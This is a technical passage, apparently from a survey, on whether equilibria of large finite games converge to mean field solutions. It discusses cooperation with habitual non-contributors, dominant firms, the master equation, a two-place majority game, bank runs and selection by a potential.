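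If there are n non-contributors and a rational player imitates them, the outcome is the same as with n + 1 non-contributors and no deviation. The other players can react only to the extent that they can tell n from n + 1. When each player is independently a non-contributor with probability z, the relevant measure is the probability of the most likely number of non-contributors among the other players. For z = 0.05, it is again 0.18 with 100 players and 0.018 with 10,000.

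A rational player must do about as well as the non-contributors, because they can always imitate one. But in every period a non-contributor gets 1 more than a contributor. Both can hold only if rational players seldom contribute. Their theorem applies to payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Payoffs in the contribution game range over an interval of length about 4, so the advantage of 1 becomes 1/4, and the bound on how often rational players contribute is

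(1 + 1/4)/(1/4) × 0.018, or about 9% of the time, for 10,000 players.

For a million players it is about 0.9%. With 100 players it is 90%, which excludes very little.

This bound does not depend on the discount factor. Accidental mistakes are drawn anew in every period, so patient players can detect a persistent shirker by averaging over many periods. But the number of habitual non-contributors is drawn once for the whole game, so players cannot learn by waiting whether one of them is a rational player imitating the rest. The 2020 theorem therefore rules out cooperation even among players patient enough for the folk theorem to apply.

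A few such people are enough. The measure is only 0.37 if the population contains one on average, and it falls to 0.04 with an average of 100. But the argument needs real uncertainty about their number. If everyone knows that exactly 40 people never contribute, a 41st is visible. Knowing only that the number is even also makes the bound uninformative, because an odd count reveals a deviator.

### Watching people individually

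So far the players have observed only totals, but an authority or neighbour who sees what each person does can punish the one responsible. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies a game in which one large player observes each of many small players' actions with noise. If the large player's number of actions stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria still approach those of the game with a continuum of small players.

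In the epidemic, this result means that a government choosing between two decrees cannot make its choice depend noticeably on each of a million residents, even if it has a noisy health record for every one of them.

Observing individual players matters when the response can also target individuals. Suppose an authority audits each player in the contribution game with probability 0.05 per period and fines anyone it finds did not contribute. Deciding not to contribute saves about 0.9 and raises the expected fine by 0.9 × 0.05 × F, so a fine of F = 20 is enough for any N. Players who intend to contribute are still fined for accidental failures, by 0.05 per period on average. The authority's set of possible actions now grows with N, because it can fine any subset of the players, and so does the number of audits. This is how the 1998 result is compatible with successful large groups. Sugaya and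 Wolitzky's 2026 paper gives the example of Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which monitors the sales of more than 7,000 producers and can impound an offender's syrup.

Fines that follow a fixed rule pose no problem for the reduction. The modeller includes the expected fine in the reward r, and the representative player then finds it best to contribute. The limit fails only when the punishment is a strategic response by other players to one person's action.

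Players can also punish one another in pairs. In a prisoner's dilemma where players meet at random and recognise their partners, each pair can run its own trigger strategy. A habitual defector then disrupts cooperation only in their own pairs. But a given pair among 10,000 players meets about once in 10,000 periods, so the threat of punishment deters defection only if (1 − γ)N is small. In a contagion strategy, a player who has met a defector defects against everyone. This strategy needs only (1 − γ) log N to be small, which is a much weaker condition, but a single habitual defector is enough to start the collapse of cooperation.

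In 2020, Sugaya and Wolitzky left open how far their impossibility result extends to players with known identities. They returned to the question in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023) and found that cooperation still fails if the habitual action secures more than the population's average payoff. Voluntary contributions to a public good fail in this way even when the group can reward contributors alone, because a free rider enjoys the good without contributing. Contributions become possible again if the group can target punishments at non-contributors.

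### A player who grows large

A single player can also come to matter when no one is watching for deviations, for example if a firm grows until it has far more than 1/N of the influence on a market.

Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2011), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, study stationary equilibria of games in which a player's state has no upper limit. In their main example, a firm's state x is the quality of its product, and its revenue is proportional to

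(x + 1)^θ / (the average of (y + 1)^θ over all firms),

where θ measures how much consumers care about quality. Suppose 999 firms have x + 1 = 10 and one has x + 1 = 10,000. With θ = 1/2, the leader takes about 3% of the market. With θ = 1 it takes half, and the other firms cannot sensibly ignore what it does.

Whether such a leader emerges depends on the incentive to keep growing. Each period, a firm invests a at a constant unit cost. Its quality rises one step with probability (1 − δ)αa/(1 + αa) and falls one step with probability δ/(1 + αa), where δ reflects depreciation and α the effectiveness of investment. On average, quality falls whenever a is below δ/(α(1 − δ)), which is 0.11 for δ = 0.1 and α = 1. If θ is below 1, each further step in quality adds less revenue than the one before, so a firm far ahead cuts its investment below this level and its quality drifts back down. If θ is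 1 or more, the returns to quality do not decline, and a leader may keep investing heavily at any size.

Adlakha and colleagues prove that when θ < 1, a stationary equilibrium exists and its policy is nearly optimal in large finite markets, even compared with policies that track every competitor. When θ ≥ 1, they expect the market to become concentrated, and a stationary equilibrium may not exist.

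The general condition is that the distribution of states has a light tail, meaning that very large states x are rare enough for the average of xᵖ to be finite, where p depends on how large players affect the others' payoffs. No firm then comes to dominate. Earlier work assumed that the equilibrium itself had a light tail, which the modeller can check only after solving the game. Adlakha and colleagues derive the light tail from the rules of the game, mainly from two requirements. The payoff from a higher state must stop rising as the state grows, and the best actions at large states must make the state fall on average.

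The same reasoning applies to other ways of growing. If firms also learn from better competitors, those spillovers alone must be worth less than the break-even investment of δ/(α(1 − δ)). Otherwise, large firms could keep growing by learning from one another without investing. If a firm's costs fall with its accumulated experience, then once the firm is large, its experience must fade faster than production renews it. Otherwise, the industry may become concentrated even though all firms started out the same.

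These conditions are sufficient, but Adlakha and colleagues do not prove that concentration follows whenever the conditions fail. Their model also has only individual shocks, so it leaves out common noise that could help or hurt all the large firms at once.

A game with a major player must specify from the beginning who that player is, so it does not suit an industry in which all the firms follow the same rules, and possibly the same policy, and luck decides which of them becomes dominant. Before that happens, every firm's problem must include the chance of becoming dominant. The representative player's problem cannot include that chance, because in that problem no choice by the player ever moves the distribution.

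## Whether equilibria of large finite games approach the representative-player solution

One kind of result is that if everybody in a large finite game follows a mean field equilibrium, no player can gain much by deviating. The theorem of Cui and colleagues and the uniform bounds of Djete and Touzi are of this kind. A different claim is that the exact equilibria of finite games approach a mean field equilibrium as the number of players grows. A modeller who uses the representative player to predict what a large population will do usually needs this second claim, which can fail where the first holds.

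Convergence is harder to prove because every finite game has its own equilibrium policy πᴺ, and these policies may depend more and more sharply on the distribution as N grows. If they all share one Lipschitz constant, the proof is short. With finitely many states, actions and periods, some subsequence of the policies converges uniformly to a policy π. The payoff error in the approximation theorem goes to zero uniformly over policies with that constant, so the gain from deviating from π in the limit is the limit of the gains in the finite games. Those gains are never positive, so π is a mean field equilibrium. The same proof works with a major player. But the policies need not share a constant, and the punishment strategies that sustain cooperation in populations of any size don't share one.

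An early economics paper, Green's *Continuum and finite-player noncooperative models of competition* (1984), defined what it means for a game with a continuum of players to be the limit of finite games. It also gave conditions under which the limit of equilibria of the finite games is an equilibrium of the limit game.

Convergence can fail even when the mean field equilibrium is unique and no player punishes another. Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium for a Certain Class of Mean Field Games*, gives a family of examples. In one of them, all players start at 0, and a player who moves to position y has a total cost of y²/2 + σy, where σ is the average of the cubes of the other players' positions. The best choice is y = −σ. In the limit, all players face the same σ and so choose the same y. Then σ = y³, so y = −y³, and the only equilibrium is to stay at 0. With ten players,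 it is also an equilibrium for five to go to 3 and five to −3. For a player at 3, the other players' cubes are four of 27 and five of −27, which average −3, so 3 is the best reply. For any even N, it is an equilibrium for half the players to go to √(N − 1) and half to −√(N − 1), and these positions move further from 0 as the population grows. A single player's effect on σ doesn't vanish in this equilibrium because positions are unbounded and cubing magnifies large ones.

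### The master equation

The main tool for proving convergence is the master equation, in which the maximising policy also moves the distribution. In a game without a major player, its solution, the value function Vₜ(x, μ), nearly solves the finite game. The tagged player's exact equation in the finite game has almost the same form, but the next distribution is random, with deviations of order 1/√N from its mean. If V is smooth in μ, the first-order effects of these deviations average to zero, so the randomness changes the average of V only by order 1/N. The proof then works back from the final period, comparing V with the finite game's value function and showing that the players' choices do not magnify the error too much.

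*The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015) proves that equilibria of large finite games converge to the representative-player solution in continuous time, with common noise. It assumes the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, under which the master equation has a unique smooth solution, and uses that solution to show that both the players' values and their paths converge.

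Höfer and colleagues do not assume monotonicity, but their result covers only the short games with small time steps for which they proved uniqueness. In these games, the finite game's values and policies converge uniformly to the representative-player solution as N grows. The convergence holds even at distributions that the equilibrium never reaches, so the solution also approximates how players in a large finite game would respond to an unexpected change in the population's distribution.

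Two 2026 papers give convergence rates. Bayraktar and Horikawa (2026), in *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control*, study a continuous-time game in which players respond to one another's actions as well as states, and control how strongly noise moves their states. Under a monotonicity condition, the mean squared difference between a player's action in the N-player equilibrium and in the mean field equilibrium is at most C/N for some constant C, so the typical difference is at most of order 1/√N. In *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (2026), each player's action depends only on time and the player's own state. The squared error is at most a constant times the rate at which the empirical distribution of N independent draws approaches the true one. This rate is slower when the state has more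 dimensions.

### What the players can react to

The players in Bayraktar and Horikawa's model use open-loop controls, which depend only on the random shocks, so everyone else's actions stay the same when player 1 deviates. Under closed-loop controls, which depend on everybody's current state, the others respond. An open-loop equilibrium therefore need not be a closed-loop equilibrium, or vice versa.

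For open-loop controls, Lacker's earlier work gives a nearly complete answer by showing that limits of approximate equilibria are weak equilibria and that every weak equilibrium is such a limit.

*On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit* (Lacker, 2018) extended the first half of this result to closed-loop controls. The difficulty is that everybody's policy might depend heavily on player 1, so that a deviation by player 1 would move the whole population. Lacker's proof shows that only a few players can have such influence at once.

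The proof relies on each player's state having its own random shocks, so any outcome that can occur after player k deviates could also have occurred without the deviation. Let ζₖ be the probability of the realized outcome with the deviation divided by its probability without it. If nobody deviates, ζₖ has mean 1. Its variance is at most some number v, because a deviator can change their own drift only by a bounded amount. The ratios of different players are uncorrelated because their shocks are independent, so the average of all N ratios has variance at most v/N. If the deviator is a randomly chosen player, the probability of any event therefore changes by at most √(v/N).

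By the same calculation, at most v/δ² players can each raise the probability of a given event by more than δ. If v = 1, for example, at most 100 players can each raise the probability that the population's average exceeds a given level by more than ten percentage points, regardless of N.

Lacker shows that every limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria is a weak equilibrium. If there is only one weak equilibrium, as under monotonicity, the finite equilibria converge to it. The theorem requires bounded, continuous rewards and drifts and a convexity condition, and it does not cover common noise or a major player. Lacker also proved that every strong equilibrium is a limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria, but left open whether every weak one is. Some weak equilibria are not random mixtures of strong ones.

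### A game with three solutions and one limit

These theorems show that limits are mean field equilibria of some kind, but not which ones. In *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018) determined which ones are limits for a game in which each player is in place A or place B. Players can move at any moment, and moving at rate a reduces their payoff by a²/2 per unit of time. Let m be the share of the other players in A minus the share in B. When the game ends at time T, a player in A receives m and a player in B receives −m, so everyone wants to be with the majority.

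Suppose that 55% of the players start in A, that T = 2, and that everybody expects B to finish with a lead of L. At the end, being in B is worth 2L more than being in A. At an earlier time t the difference is only 2L/(1 + L(T − t)), because a player in A can still move. The best rate of moving from A to B equals this difference. Someone who starts in A is then still there at the end with probability 1/(1 + LT)², so B's actual lead is

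1 − 2 × 0.55/(1 + 2L)².

The expectation is correct when this equals L, which happens at L = 0.849 and L = 0.033. If everybody instead expects A to win, 0.45 replaces 0.55, and the only solution is a lead of 0.882. The game therefore has three mean field equilibria, in which 94%, 48% or 8% of the players finish in A. If T is below about 0.84, only the 94% equilibrium exists, because the majority has too little time to change sides.

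A finite game in which players see everyone's current place has only one equilibrium, and Cecchin and colleagues proved that nobody in it ever leaves the majority. Their proof works backward from the end. Suppose more players are in A than in B. At the end, being in A is better than being in B, and a player in A benefits from having one more player there. As long as both advantages are positive, only players in B move, and each move helps those already in A. Going backward in time, each advantage can therefore shrink only in proportion to its own size, so it never reaches zero.

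When A starts ahead, its lead can only grow. Both solutions in which B wins require the lead to fall below zero, so no sequence of these finite equilibria approaches them. Those two solutions are equilibria for the representative player because that player takes the future path of the lead as given. In the finite game, players respond to the lead they see, and near the end, whichever place is ahead will stay ahead.

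From any uneven start, the players' paths converge to the solution in which the initial majority wins, with an error of order 1/√N. The constant in this error grows without limit as the start approaches an even split, where the master equation's solution jumps. With two units of time left, the value of being in A rather than B jumps from −0.63 to 0.63 as A goes from barely behind to barely ahead. The master equation then has several solutions with jumps and no smooth one. The finite games converge to the entropy solution, a concept also used for shock waves. In simulations from an exactly even split, each place won half the time, but Cecchin and colleagues did not prove this.

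*On non-uniqueness in mean field games* (2019) proves the same kind of selection in another two-state game, where players again follow the majority.

Whether the solutions are exact equilibria of the finite game depends on what players observe. Suppose their starting places are independent draws, and each player sees only the date and their own place. If the others follow the schedule that leads to B, their expected final lead for B is exactly 0.849 for every N, whatever a deviator does. Rewards are linear in the lead, so the deviator's best reply is to follow the same schedule. All three solutions are then exact equilibria for every N. If players can see one another, each can gain an amount of order 1/N by responding to chance variation in the lead. None of the three schedules is then an exact equilibrium, and only the one in which A wins has an exact equilibrium near it.

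### Bank runs

Finite games can have several equilibria too. *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (Nutz, San Martin and Tan, 2019) studies depositors who choose when to withdraw their savings. Each depositor has a private signal that becomes more worrying over time, and each withdrawal makes staying less attractive for the rest. At any date, a depositor therefore withdraws if the share of others who have left is at or above that depositor's threshold.

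Suppose that, at some date, 10% of depositors withdraw whatever the others do and 10% stay whatever the others do. Each of the other 80% wants to withdraw if the share withdrawing exceeds a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 30% and 70%. If a share u between 30% and 70% has withdrawn, the share who want to withdraw is 0.1 + 2(u − 0.3). In the limit there are three equilibria, in which 10%, 50% or 90% of depositors withdraw.

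In the finite game, n depositors have independently drawn thresholds. If k of them withdraw, each of those k sees k − 1 others withdraw, while each depositor who stays sees k withdraw. So k withdrawals are an equilibrium if exactly k depositors have thresholds of at most (k − 1)/n and nobody has a threshold between (k − 1)/n and k/n.

An interval of length 1/n near 50% contains two thresholds on average, so it is empty with probability e⁻², or 13.5%. Equilibrium requires such an interval to be empty and also requires exactly k depositors to have thresholds of at most (k − 1)/n. When k rises by one, the number of these depositors rises by two on average, so it equals k about once. The expected number of equilibria near 50% is therefore about 0.135, however large the bank. There are none at least 86% of the time, so no sequence of finite equilibria can converge to the middle solution. This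 problem doesn't arise near 10%, because very few depositors have thresholds close by, so only those who would withdraw regardless do so.

Nutz and colleagues prove a general version of this. A mean field equilibrium is a limit of finite ones if an extra withdrawal prompts, on average, fewer than one further withdrawal. If it prompts sufficiently more than one, the equilibrium is not a limit and can appear only as one possible outcome of a random limit. In the borderline case of exactly one, the equilibrium may or may not be a limit. Small sampling differences can then remove it, and the finite equilibria may converge to a random mixture.

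The middle solution is still an approximate equilibrium. If every depositor with a threshold below 50% withdraws, only those with thresholds close to 50% make the wrong choice, and they lose very little. But as Nutz and colleagues stress, there may be no exact equilibrium near an approximate one.

### Selection by a potential

The game with places A and B has another property that identifies the surviving solution. Its three equilibria are all stationary points of a single optimisation problem, which is to choose everybody's moving rates to minimise

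total moving costs per player − m(T)²/2.

The game's potential is −0.206 if A wins, −0.142 if B wins clearly and 0.002 if B wins narrowly. The finite games approach the solution with the lowest potential.

Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*, prove that limits of finite open-loop equilibria minimise the potential in games with linear dynamics and costs that are quadratic in each player's own state and action. The costs may depend on the population's average state in more general ways. Averaging the N players' optimality conditions gives the conditions for a single control problem whose state is the population's average. Averaging the individual shocks leaves noise of order 1/√N in that problem. As N grows, the noise and some small extra costs vanish, and every limit of the average minimises the remaining problem. For almost every starting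 average there is only one minimiser, so the finite equilibria converge. In their symmetric examples with several minimisers, the limit is random and each minimiser is equally likely.

The minimiser of the potential is not necessarily the best outcome for the players. In the game with places A and B, players receive m(T)² on average at the end, but the potential counts only half of this, so that the effect of one player's move on the potential equals that player's private reward. Cecchin and colleagues report that François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom found a linear-quadratic game in which finite equilibria do not select the solution that is best for the representative player.

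Graber proposes another way to choose an equilibrium, based on Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium, which must survive small random mistakes by all the players. Graber adds noise to the mean field game and lets the noise shrink to zero, which again leads to an entropy solution, and bounds the error at each level of noise. The method applies to games whose equilibrium depends on a single number. Graber regards such selection principles as modelling choices, since different ones may select different equilibria. Cecchin and Dianetti say it is largely open which mean field equilibria reflect play in finite games, even for potential games.

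### Advice and prediction

The approximation theorem is enough for someone recommending a rule to a large population. If every player receives the schedule that leads to B, no one can gain more than a tiny amount by ignoring it, even though 55% of the players start in A. But the same solution is a misleading prediction of what players will do unprompted if they can see one another and pursue even small gains. If they ignore gains of order 1/N, the schedule may persist, and it may predict their behavior better than the exact equilibrium does.

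When a game has only a few states, a modeller can compute the exact equilibrium for a moderate N to check which solution it approaches. With 100 other players, the game with places A and B reduces to 101 ordinary differential equations, which a computer can solve backwards from the final time.
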